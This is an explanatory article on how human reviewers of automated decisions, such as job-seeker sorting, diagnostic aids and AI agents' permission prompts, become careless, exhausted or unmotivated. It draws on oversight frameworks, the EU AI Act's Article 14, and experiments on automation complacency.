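# Learned carelessness, exhaustion and loss of motivation in people who approve automated decisions

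## What repeated approval asks of a person, and where the three states are named

Learned carelessness, exhaustion and loss of motivation are three states in which people who approve automated decisions stop catching the wrong ones. Software now sorts job seekers, flags medical scans and edits files. Because it makes mistakes, many organisations have a person, the reviewer, approve or reject its outputs before or after they take effect. A reviewer with learned carelessness has grown used to skipping checks because skipping them has so far had no visible bad result. An exhausted reviewer is too tired to concentrate and judge well. A reviewer who has lost motivation could still check but is less willing to make the effort.

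The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019. It sorted job seekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support each person got. Advisers supervised the algorithm and could override it. In a hypothetical batch of 100 profiles, the algorithm has placed 97 correctly. For each profile, the adviser has to decide from the person's circumstances which category fits, compare it with the algorithm's choice, and change that choice if the two differ. Nothing marks the three errors, so every profile needs the same work, even though 97 times the adviser ends up giving an approval they could have given without checking.

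Approving all hundred unread would also give 97 correct results. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, then *e* × (1 − *c*) of all outputs go through wrong, leaving aside correct outputs that the reviewer overturns by mistake. With *e* at 3%, an adviser who goes from catching every error to catching none raises the number of wrong results from 0 to 3 in a hundred. A manager could easily miss a change that small, and could only notice it if someone eventually found out which placements were wrong.

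Some items take much more work to review than others. The EDPS gives the example that confirming a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. The load is heavier for people who supervise AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally stop to ask permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that at each stop an approver must assess the step as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, follow the agent's plan, and keep in mind what it has already done. Other reviewers check an AI system's work afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who read logs of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and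 had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week.

### Terms

Approval is a reviewer's decision to let an automated output stand, whether or not the reviewer examined it. Checking means looking at information, independent of the system's verdict, that could show the output is wrong. An adviser checks by reading the job seeker's work history, not by rereading the category the system assigned. The difference matters because only approval is certain to be recorded. Faas and colleagues describe a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and a gate that people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

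The error rate is the share of automated outputs that are in fact wrong, 3% in the invented example.

Automation bias is using a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, which can lead the reviewer to miss failures. Whether a reviewer is complacent therefore depends on the standard. A glance that would be complacent for a cancer scan may be enough for a spelling correction.

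Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, such as an approval prompt. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes rotating operators across tasks "to avoid habituation", along with a maximum workload per shift and fake anomalies to keep operators attentive. A seeded error is a wrong output that someone inserts on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it.

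### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, named the three states together in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that the reviewer, whom they called an "oversight person", is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

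*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person who can only watch lacks it, as does one who has only a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or a chance to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. Some Polish advisers came close to lacking causal power. According to the EDPS, local managers in some places discouraged or prohibited overrides, so an adviser there who checked every file carefully might still change nothing.

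*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. The knowledge can have gaps as long as it is good enough for the purpose. In a review queue, much of it doesn't carry over from one item to the next, since an adviser who knows all about one job seeker may still know very little about the next. The reviewer regains this knowledge by checking each new item.

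*Self-control* means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and follow through. Sterz and colleagues include the ability to keep one's attention on the task. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull and uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Severe lack of sleep can also cause a loss of self-control.

*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the interests of users and others. Someone who lacks the motivation to do the job properly, has a conflicting interest, or bears ill will fails this condition even if they meet the other three. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax records against the income welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Many employees processed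 the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. These employees may have worked hard at the wrong thing without losing their motivation, so unfitting intentions include more than loss of motivation.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, which gives them the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this account, a reviewer too exhausted to direct their own attention lacks self-control and is not fully responsible for the errors they miss. A reviewer who approves the same wrong output only because they no longer want to check, and who still meets the other three conditions, is ineffective but responsible.

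### How the paper places each state

Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder the four conditions, grouped under the system's technical design, the individual, and the working environment. All three states fall under the individual, but they do not have equal standing there.

Exhaustion has an entry of its own, as a hindrance: a state in which the person "feels tired and worn out". Motivation also has its own entry, but as a help. It is what leads people to start goal-directed behaviour, intensify it and persist with it, and the harm comes from its absence. (The design of the job, which affects motivation, is a separate factor under the environment.)

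Learned carelessness comes up at the end of the entry on automation bias, as a possible later effect of that bias, and has no entry of its own. When a system works reliably, it becomes rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and they then know too little about what the system is doing. If nothing bad follows for some time, the result may be learned carelessness, a term that Sterz and colleagues take from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

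The paper links these factors to the four conditions in both its text and a summary table, but the two versions differ slightly.

| State | Conditions at risk, in the text | Conditions at risk, in the summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Self-control, epistemic access | Self-control, epistemic access, fitting intentions |
| Loss of motivation (the absence of "motivation") | Fitting intentions, self-control, epistemic access | Fitting intentions, self-control, epistemic access |
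| Learned carelessness (within "automation bias") | Self-control or fitting intentions, after automation bias has already reduced epistemic access | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions, for automation bias as a whole |

The entry on exhaustion gives no reason for the extra mark against intentions. One possible reason is that tired people often stop caring about a task. If so, exhaustion works partly through motivation, and the two factors are less separate than the list makes them look. The authors write that one could interpret learned carelessness as a problem of self-control or as an issue that leads to intentions unfit for the role. By their own formula, this choice decides whether the careless reviewer is to blame.

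None of the three states affects causal power, because a careless, exhausted or unmotivated reviewer still has a button that works. In the summary table, all three put the same remaining conditions at risk, so you can't tell which state a reviewer is in from which condition has failed.

Sterz and colleagues call their paper conceptual, say that the factors in their list are examples and may overlap, and add that parts of the mapping still need considerable empirical research. They give no data on how soon any of the states sets in, or at what volume of review.

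Later writers have reworded the four conditions, and the wording affects which states the conditions can capture. Faas and colleagues stay close to the original. In their version, self-control means that overseers can hold their attention on the task and act on what they see. The corresponding condition in the EDPS's 2025 paper is "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This condition leaves out attention, where exhaustion would most obviously fit, although the EDPS warns elsewhere in the paper that operators may not be in a psychological or cognitive state to take control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) glosses fitting intentions as being "willing and able" to do the job diligently and attentively. This combines willingness and ability in one condition, although the distinction between them is what separates loss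 of motivation from exhaustion.

### Later names for the problem

Work on AI agents mostly uses the term "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues use it for users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, traces the term to computer security. Some of the users it covers had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because otherwise they had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a closely related term, "consent fatigue", to describe how repeated requests for consent may make each further prompt less effective as a safeguard.

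"Fatigue" is a questionable word for all this because it suggests exhaustion, and a person who switches the prompts off in the first hour is probably not exhausted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, lists fatigue as one possible reason for repeated approval, alongside habit and a need to keep moving. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving an agent's actions while caring only whether the final result worked. They also checked more closely when the stakes seemed higher, which a tired or careless person might not do.

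Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Agents produce more activity than people can review, and scrutiny then weakens through automation bias, "decision fatigue" from repeated approval requests, and perhaps eventually reviewers' disengagement. These closely resemble the three states, but Reid and colleagues describe disengagement as something the earlier problems may progress to, whereas Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and motivation as separate factors. Reid and colleagues also warn that saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

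### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, paragraph 4 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to supply them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under point (b), overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely automatically, or to over-rely, on the system's output, a tendency known in the text as automation bias.

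The law covers automation bias, from which learned carelessness may grow, according to Sterz and colleagues. It does not mention tiredness or motivation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found no explanation for this choice in its legislative history. They also object that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while the bias arises at the organisation that uses the system and assigns people to oversee it. Awareness is also a modest requirement, since an adviser may know that people over-rely on algorithms and still approve profiles without reading them.

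Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current dates. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their field of use, such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

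## Learned carelessness: how uneventful approvals teach people to skip checks

A reviewer can show automation bias, the tendency named in Article 14, on the first day of the job. Learned carelessness takes longer because it develops as the reviewer repeatedly skips checks without apparent harm. The concept of learned carelessness comes from German research on workplace accidents. Psychologists later applied it to automation, but more tentatively than recent writing on oversight might suggest.

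### A theory about accidents

According to the theory of learned carelessness (*gelernte Sorglosigkeit* in German), people who behave unsafely and suffer no bad result develop the attitude that all is well and will stay well. Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt set out the theory in the 1997 proceedings of a psychology congress. Raue and Schneider (2019) describe the attitude in almost the same words in *Psychological Perspectives on Perceived Safety*: "everything is fine and will remain fine". In LMU München's 2016 dossier on preventing accidents at work, *Mit Hilfe psychologischer Erkenntnisse Arbeitsunfällen vorbeugen*, Tamara Kaschner explains why such a theory is useful. German workplaces have good technical protection, yet they had almost 970,000 accidents in 2012, 677 of them fatal, and according to statistics a large share of accidents are due to unsafe behaviour.

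People learn carelessness through operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more or less frequent depending on what follows it. Skipping a precaution immediately saves time and effort, and usually no harm follows because the harm that the precaution guards against is rare.

*Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks* (Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues, 2010) includes an earlier stage in its summary of the theory. People first follow the precaution several times and find that they did not need it because no hazard occurred. They then begin to skip it, and the continuing absence of harm reinforces the omission.

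While an adviser still reads every job seeker's file, a month without errors is good evidence that the algorithm works. Once the adviser stops reading the files, a month with no known errors shows only that nobody has complained, but it may feel much the same to the adviser.

### What has to be in place

People learn to skip a precaution only if it takes effort. In *Fahrlässigkeit*, an article on negligence in business that draws on Frey's later statements of the theory, Helfrich and Hölter (2022) see self-interest as the original motive for carelessness. People want to succeed and to avoid effort, so if an easy course of action turns out well, or at least has no bad consequences, they become more likely to repeat it in comparable situations.

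People also have to feel that they could handle the risk. Kaschner writes that the theory applies especially to risks that people consider controllable, such as running down a staircase. Reviewers might feel in control because they expect to spot a really bad output at a glance or can reverse an approval afterwards. If so, an override button meant to help them correct errors could also make them check less carefully. Helfrich and Hölter describe a late stage in which people believe they have everything under control and ignore or suppress signs of danger.

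Reviewers can also learn carelessness from other people. Helfrich and Hölter point to high-status colleagues whose relaxed attitude to safety measures others admire and imitate. A new reviewer who watches a senior colleague clear the morning's queue in ten minutes may pick up the habit even without a run of uneventful approvals of their own. Some organisations encourage this by tolerating negligence as long as the results are right. The LMU München dossier advises employers to criticise risky behaviour openly and not to reward speed or excessive output. A bonus based on files per hour lets reviewers earn more by skipping checks.

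It is less clear whether careless people know they are being careless. Aust, Möhlenbrink and Jipp (2011), in *Operationalization of Learned Carelessness*, describe people who omit precautions "against better judgment", which implies that they do know. Helfrich and Hölter treat negligence as a mistake made by someone who is unaware, or not fully aware, of breaking a norm. They add that German criminal law recognises two forms. In conscious negligence, people see that harm is possible but breach their duty by trusting that it won't happen. In unconscious negligence, they don't foresee the harm, though with reasonable care they could have.

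A careless reviewer could plausibly start out knowing that they ought to open the file and, a year later, no longer think of it. This change is relevant to whether the reviewer is to blame, a question Sterz and colleagues left open. Helfrich and Hölter would hold the reviewer responsible at both stages. They argue that such mistakes look like a lack of ability but come largely from people's motives, including the wish to avoid effort, even if people are mostly unaware of them.

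### The two loops

Dietrich Manzey and Elin Bahner took up the idea in research on automation in 2005. It also appeared in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the review from which Sterz and colleagues borrowed the term. Parasuraman and Manzey examined experiments on complacency and on automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, and proposed a single model for both.

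The model starts from complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular automated system. It depends partly on the system, such as how reliable it is, and partly on the person, such as their attitude to technology. Someone can have a high potential and still check everything. The tendency is more likely to affect behaviour when the person is busy, since, according to the review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. The person then looks at less of the information that could show the output to be wrong, or looks at it without taking it in. In the model, this is attentional bias.

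Suppose an adviser no longer opens the work history of people whom the algorithm has placed in the middle category. If the placement is correct, the approval is correct too, and the adviser has saved a few minutes. That uneventful result raises the complacency potential, so the adviser is more likely to skip the next check. This is a positive feedback loop, meaning that a change amplifies itself. If the placement is wrong and the adviser finds out, the adviser trusts the system less and goes back to checking, which is a negative feedback loop.

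Parasuraman and Manzey proposed the positive loop as a hypothesis, by analogy with a theory about accidents. They wrote that the process "resembles" learned carelessness and that it "might" occur, but they had not observed reviewers becoming careless in this way. Later papers on human oversight that list learned carelessness among the dangers rely on that analogy.

In the same year, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested the two loops with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. Students who had received twenty correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to accept a wrong one than students who had received five, but one early failure made students check more for the rest of the session. The experiment therefore supported the negative loop more strongly than the positive one, although two hours may be too short for carelessness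 to develop.

### How errors go unseen

The negative loop can only start if the reviewer learns of an error, and a reviewer who checks less learns of fewer errors. If *e* is again the error rate and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, the chance of finding an error in any one output is *e* × *c*, and the chance of finding none in *n* outputs is (1 − *e* × *c*)ⁿ. This assumes that errors occur independently and that the reviewer never hears about the ones they miss.

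If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 0.8% chance of finding one in any given output. The chance that they find none in 100 outputs is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. For a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors, that chance is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

| Share of errors caught | Chance of seeing no error in 100 outputs | Chance of seeing no error in 1,000 outputs | Average number of outputs per error seen | Share of clean 100-output records that hide at least one missed error |
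|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 0.03% | 125 | 18% |
| 20% | 82% | 14% | 500 | 55% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | No error ever seen | 63% |

Both reviewers use the same system, but the one who checks less is much more likely to have a clean record. The reassuring record results from checking less, yet it seems to justify doing so. If each reviewer took the rate of errors they had seen as the system's error rate, the careful one would on average estimate 0.8% and the other 0.2%, a quarter as high.

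A clean record should count for less when the reviewer did little checking. Suppose a reviewer doesn't know whether a system gets 1% or 0.1% of outputs wrong. If they catch 80% of errors, their chance of finding none in 100 outputs is 92% at the lower error rate and 45% at the higher one. A clean run is then about twice as likely with the better system, so it is a fair reason to trust the system more. If they catch only 20% of errors, the chances are 98% and 82%, so a clean run is very weak evidence. A reviewer who gives both runs the same weight will grow more confident with each clean batch, even if they didn't read it.

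Reviewing more outputs doesn't quickly solve the problem. After 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has almost certainly caught one, but about one in seven of those who catch 20% still hasn't. At fifty outputs a day, the more careful reviewer catches an error every two or three days, while the less careful one catches one every ten working days and may find it easier to dismiss as a fluke.

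Reviewers can also learn of missed errors through complaints or audits, which the calculation leaves out. How often this happens varies a great deal between jobs. In the life-support simulation, a wrong repair left a red alarm on. A job seeker put in the wrong category may never find out, and even if they complain, the complaint may not reach the adviser who approved the placement.

### Simulated pilots who stop looking

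The loops describe when checking should decline, but not how a check disappears from a procedure that a person knows well. Lüdtke and Möbus (2005), in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, studied this with a computer model of a pilot. The model starts with the correct procedure and degrades it in a way they considered psychologically plausible. They then used formal verification, an exhaustive analysis by computer, to find every error that the degraded procedure could cause. They analysed the autopilot of a Piper Cheyenne, a twin-engined aircraft, in a case study at the Lufthansa Flight Training Centre. They wanted to help designers predict pilots' errors while a cockpit system was still in development.

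Lüdtke and colleagues (in the 2010 paper on flight management) show in detail how the check drops out. When their simulated pilot changes the route, it sends the new route to air traffic control and gets a reply. The controllers may have altered the altitude, so the pilot must look before activating the route. The model stores this part of the procedure as rules, which amount to three steps:

1. Look at the display to see whether the altitude profile contains changes.
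2. Store the answer in memory.
3. If the answer in memory is "no changes", activate the route.

With repetition, the model merges the first two steps into one rule. Because the display has nearly always shown no changes, the merged rule puts "no changes" into memory without checking the display. The simulated pilot still follows the third step and activates a route only if the memory holds "no changes", but the memory now always holds this. A human reviewer in this position could sincerely say that they never approve a file with a problem in it.

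The simulated pilot acquired the merged rule after the tenth repetition of the procedure and first used it in the eleventh. Lüdtke and colleagues then simulated a flight in which a fuel pump failed and the aircraft had to descend to 10,000 feet. The simulated pilot skipped the altitude check on the first route change after the failure, with no consequences. The controllers then sent a shortcut that included a climb to 11,000 feet, too high for an aircraft with that fault. The simulated pilot activated the shortcut, and the aircraft began to climb. The simulated pilot detected the climb some time later, during regular monitoring, and corrected it. When it also had to monitor a thunderstorm, it detected the climb considerably later.

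They also ran a version in which any system failure switched the simulated pilot to slower, deliberate processing. In this version, the pilot went back to the full procedure and caught the wrong altitude. In the model, then, the full rule stays in memory even after the pilot becomes careless, and the pilot can use it when something prompts it to. That would fit a reviewer who knows how to check a file and would do so if a manager were watching.

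These results come from simulations, not from people, so the tenth repetition reflects the learning algorithm and doesn't estimate how long a human would take. Lüdtke and colleagues presented the runs as hypotheses and named a comparison with human pilots as the next step. They included learned carelessness because a literature survey and questionnaire interviews with pilots and human-factors experts identified it as one of the most relevant sources of error in modern cockpits. Experts evidently find the idea convincing, but they could be wrong about how it works.

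### A rival without carelessness

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) had already offered a different account in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A connectionist model is a network of simple units that learns as experience strengthens or weakens the connections between them. When a person watches a machine do a task, the connection between a warning sign and the person's own response could weaken simply because the machine does the responding. This could happen even if the person doesn't assume that all is well, enjoy the saved effort or feel in control of the risk.

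Farrell and Lewandowsky tested their model on published laboratory findings. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, in which people monitor a task less well once a machine has taken it over. It also accounted for the effects of variability in the automation's reliability, task complexity, and periodically returning control to the operator. This gives it better empirical support than the simulated pilots have, although the experiments involved monitoring a continuous process, not approving outputs one at a time.

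Both accounts imply that monitoring declines while the automation works. They differ more over how it recovers. If people became careless because skipping checks had no bad result, a bad result should make them start checking again. But handing control back to the operator for a while reduces complacency without any bad result, which fits better with the idea that a response weakens through disuse. A defender of learned carelessness could reply that doing the task by hand reminds people how easily it goes wrong.

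### A test with airline pilots

Aust and colleagues tested the theory directly in an experiment in which commercial pilots repeatedly checked flight plans on a cockpit display. According to AOPA's *Why pencils have erasers*, a column from an American pilots' association, one group always got plans with mistakes, while the other got correct plans until the last one, which contained a serious error. In the test phase, pilots who had worked with faulty plans detected more errors than those who had seen only correct ones.

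This is what the theory predicts, and the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work. But the pilots who had seen many faulty plans had also practised finding faults and had good reason to expect another. The groups could therefore differ because these pilots became sharper, even if the others became no more careless. To separate these explanations, one would need to know whether the pilots with correct plans opened less of the relevant information as the session went on, or looked at all of it and still missed the error.

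Another result fits the theory less well. Neither the effort of checking nor the risk of skipping checks significantly affected how carelessness developed. If saved effort is the reward that teaches people to skip checks, they should drop laborious checks sooner than easy ones. A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, particularly a small one. Still, the supported part of the theory, the influence of an error-free history, is also part of the connectionist account.

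Aust and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there was little empirical research on learned carelessness. LMU München's *Ausführliche Beschreibung der Forschungsinhalte*, a summary of Frey's research, lists learned carelessness among the theories on which Frey and colleagues ran many experiments, but it gives no results for this theory.

### Trust, habituation and skill

Trust is a belief about the system, whereas learned carelessness is a tendency to skip checks, and a person can have one without the other. In the life-support experiment, students who had seen no failure rated the aid as more and more trustworthy over the first three half-hour blocks, but their checking did not decline significantly. A reviewer may also have little trust in a system and skip the checks anyway, because its mistakes have never had consequences for them.

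A harder case is a clerk who approves the output of software that reads invoices. After six months the clerk rarely opens an invoice and says that the software is always right. The clerk clearly trusts the software, and may also have learned carelessness, depending on how that belief formed. The trust has a basis if the clerk compared several hundred outputs with the invoices and found them correct, though it may still be excessive. But if the clerk stopped opening invoices in the second week, the belief rests almost entirely on approvals that nobody checked.

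Unlike learned carelessness, habituation comes from repetition alone, whatever happened after the person clicked. A programmer who allows every command from an AI agent within half a second of the prompt appearing could be in either state. One way to find out would be to change how the prompt looks. A habituated programmer should notice the new prompt and read it, at least for a while, whereas a careless one may notice it and still click "allow", having learned that reading makes no difference. A bad outcome should have the opposite effects. After an approved command has deleted a week's work, the careless programmer has a reason to start reading, while the habituated one may intend to read and find that they have already clicked. Many people are probably in both states at once, in which case neither test would give a clear answer.

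Learned carelessness is hardest to distinguish from ordinary skill, because practice also partly means dropping steps. Lüdtke and colleagues distinguish tasks that people think through from the beginning, tasks they do by stored rules, and tasks they do without conscious thought, such as steering an aircraft by hand. They place learned carelessness among the tasks done by stored rules. Merging rules is a normal way to become faster, and it does no harm when the dropped step could never have changed the decision. It went wrong for the simulated pilot because the altitude sometimes did change.

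An experienced adviser who approves a job seeker's category after ten seconds and a glance at two fields could be skilled or careless. If those two fields reveal nearly every wrong placement, the adviser has learned where to look. But if placements often go wrong because of an illness recorded only in the notes, the adviser has dropped a check that mattered. The speed of the approval doesn't show which is true, and neither does the adviser's own experience, because an adviser who skips the notes never sees the errors they would reveal.

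## When checking less is reasonable and when it is careless

An adviser who never reads the notes may still be working sensibly if the notes almost never change a placement. Checking takes time and effort, and if the system is usually right, most checks change nothing. The expected gain from each check is therefore small and shrinks as the system improves, so a sensible reviewer would check less. We cannot call that reviewer careless without saying how much checking the job needed.

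### When a check pays

With *e* again the error rate and *c* the chance of catching an error, let *L* be the loss avoided by catching it and *k* the cost of the check. A check saves *e* × *c* × *L* on average, so it pays when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a wrong output causes a loss of $500, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $2 of the reviewer's time. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4.00 on average, so it is worth doing. If 0.1% are wrong, it saves only $0.40 and isn't. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%. Over 1,000 outputs, checking everything leaves the organisation $2,000 better off if the error rate is 1% and $1,600 worse off if it is 0.1%.

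An average error rate can hide a group of outputs that needs checking. Suppose 0.1% of placements are wrong, but all the errors are in the 20 of every 1,000 files that mention an illness. Within that group, 5% are wrong. Reading those 20 files costs $40 and saves $400 on average, so a sensible adviser would read them and skip the other 980.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate, and people who check little tend to underestimate it because they see few of the errors. Even a correct estimate can go out of date. If an update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, a reviewer who had stopped checking would have no way of noticing. The formula leaves out this benefit of occasional checks. Three hundred random checks would cost $600 and have a 91% chance of catching at least one error if the rate were 1%, compared with 21% if it were 0.1%.

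The biggest difficulty is that the reviewer does the checking while somebody else usually bears the loss from a missed error. If a missed error causes the adviser only $50 worth of trouble, a check at the 1% error rate is worth $0.40 to the adviser and $4.00 to the job seeker. Skipping the check is then rational for the adviser, though the job seeker could fairly call it negligent.

### Why a missed error proves little

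In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a related objection to research on complacency. Someone who watches several instruments can't look at all of them at once, and should look only rarely at one that rarely fails. If that instrument fails between two looks, the person misses the failure even if they monitored as well as anyone could. Missed failures are therefore evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than was optimal. Moray called monitoring at the optimal rate "eutactic".

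Many experiments have measured complacency by how many automation failures people missed or how slowly they noticed them. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) call it "somewhat circular" to infer complacency only from errors, since errors are part of how researchers define it. They point to eye-tracking studies as better evidence. In one, operators who missed automation failures had also looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. This doesn't establish that they looked less than they should have.

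Merritt and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the reliability of the automation affected complacency only when operators had several tasks to do. This makes sense if part of the downside of checking is the other work a person could have done in that time, because someone with nothing else to do gives up very little by checking.

The optimal rate of checking is hard to work out and depends on which losses one counts. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* assigned losses to the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the simple rule above, in which the error rate always matters. By the model's standard, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored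 less efficiently than they could have. But their efficiency rose over time, whereas growing complacency should have lowered it.

### The "folk model" dispute

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, questioned whether complacency is a scientific concept at all. A folk model, in their sense, is an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. For example, an investigator finds that a pilot missed a failure, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and cites the missed failure as the evidence. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that this replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour into measurable parts, and that no observation could show the explanation to be wrong.

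Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending a group of related concepts that includes trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support these concepts and that researchers can measure them separately from the performance they are meant to explain.

For complacency, the reply works where someone has recorded the checking itself. If a researcher predicts that people who open fewer readings will accept more wrong diagnoses, the data can disprove the prediction. The reply does not help an accident investigator who knows only that the pilot missed something. It also does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because a researcher can measure exactly how much someone checked and still not know whether it was too little.

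### Experiments on a simulated spacecraft

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tried to answer that objection with AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation that Reichenbach and colleagues used. Other researchers had built the original version to study how stress affects performance, and later experiments on sleep loss also used it. The simulated system controls the oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a spacecraft cabin. When a part such as a valve breaks, an alarm normally goes off and an automated aid gives a diagnosis.

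To check the diagnosis, participants had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged every click. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and scored participants by the share of those they opened. Participants also had to write down the carbon dioxide level at fixed intervals and respond quickly to an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work.

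Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants encounter wrong diagnoses from an automated aid in training and only told the others that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked more thoroughly afterwards. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

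The share was much higher in a second experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). After training, engineering students supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid failed to raise the alarm for two faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one. Of the 23 students in the analysis, 74% accepted the wrong diagnosis. Those who accepted it had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was still working perfectly, while those who caught the error had opened 89%.

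Manzey and colleagues then compared three versions of the aid with unaided work, using 56 engineering students in groups of 14. One version gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one also carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between versions. In the unaided group, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

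Reichenbach and colleagues tested 88 students, half of whom had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the earlier error accepted the diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every reading needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
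| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, comparison of aids | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 |

### People who looked and did not take it in

Surprisingly, many of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it (last column of the table), so they had checked perfectly by the researchers' measure.

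In the comparison of aids, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the five who had opened every necessary reading and still accepted the diagnosis, four couldn't report the readings correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't give a clear reason for accepting its diagnosis. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four couldn't recall every reading they had checked.

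The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Five people are too few to say how common it is, but the timing data from the other experiment suggest the same thing. This way of checking is also hard to justify. In the $500 example with a 1% error rate, a check costs more than it saves on average once its chance of catching an error drops below 40%. A reviewer who opens every reading without taking it in spends nearly as much time as a real check would take, gets almost none of the benefit, and avoids only the effort of thinking.

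### Meeting failures in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all their students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training. In the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the first fault that raised no alarm, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures. By the second such fault, the difference had almost disappeared (22% against 18%), apparently because the warning-only group had now experienced a failure too.

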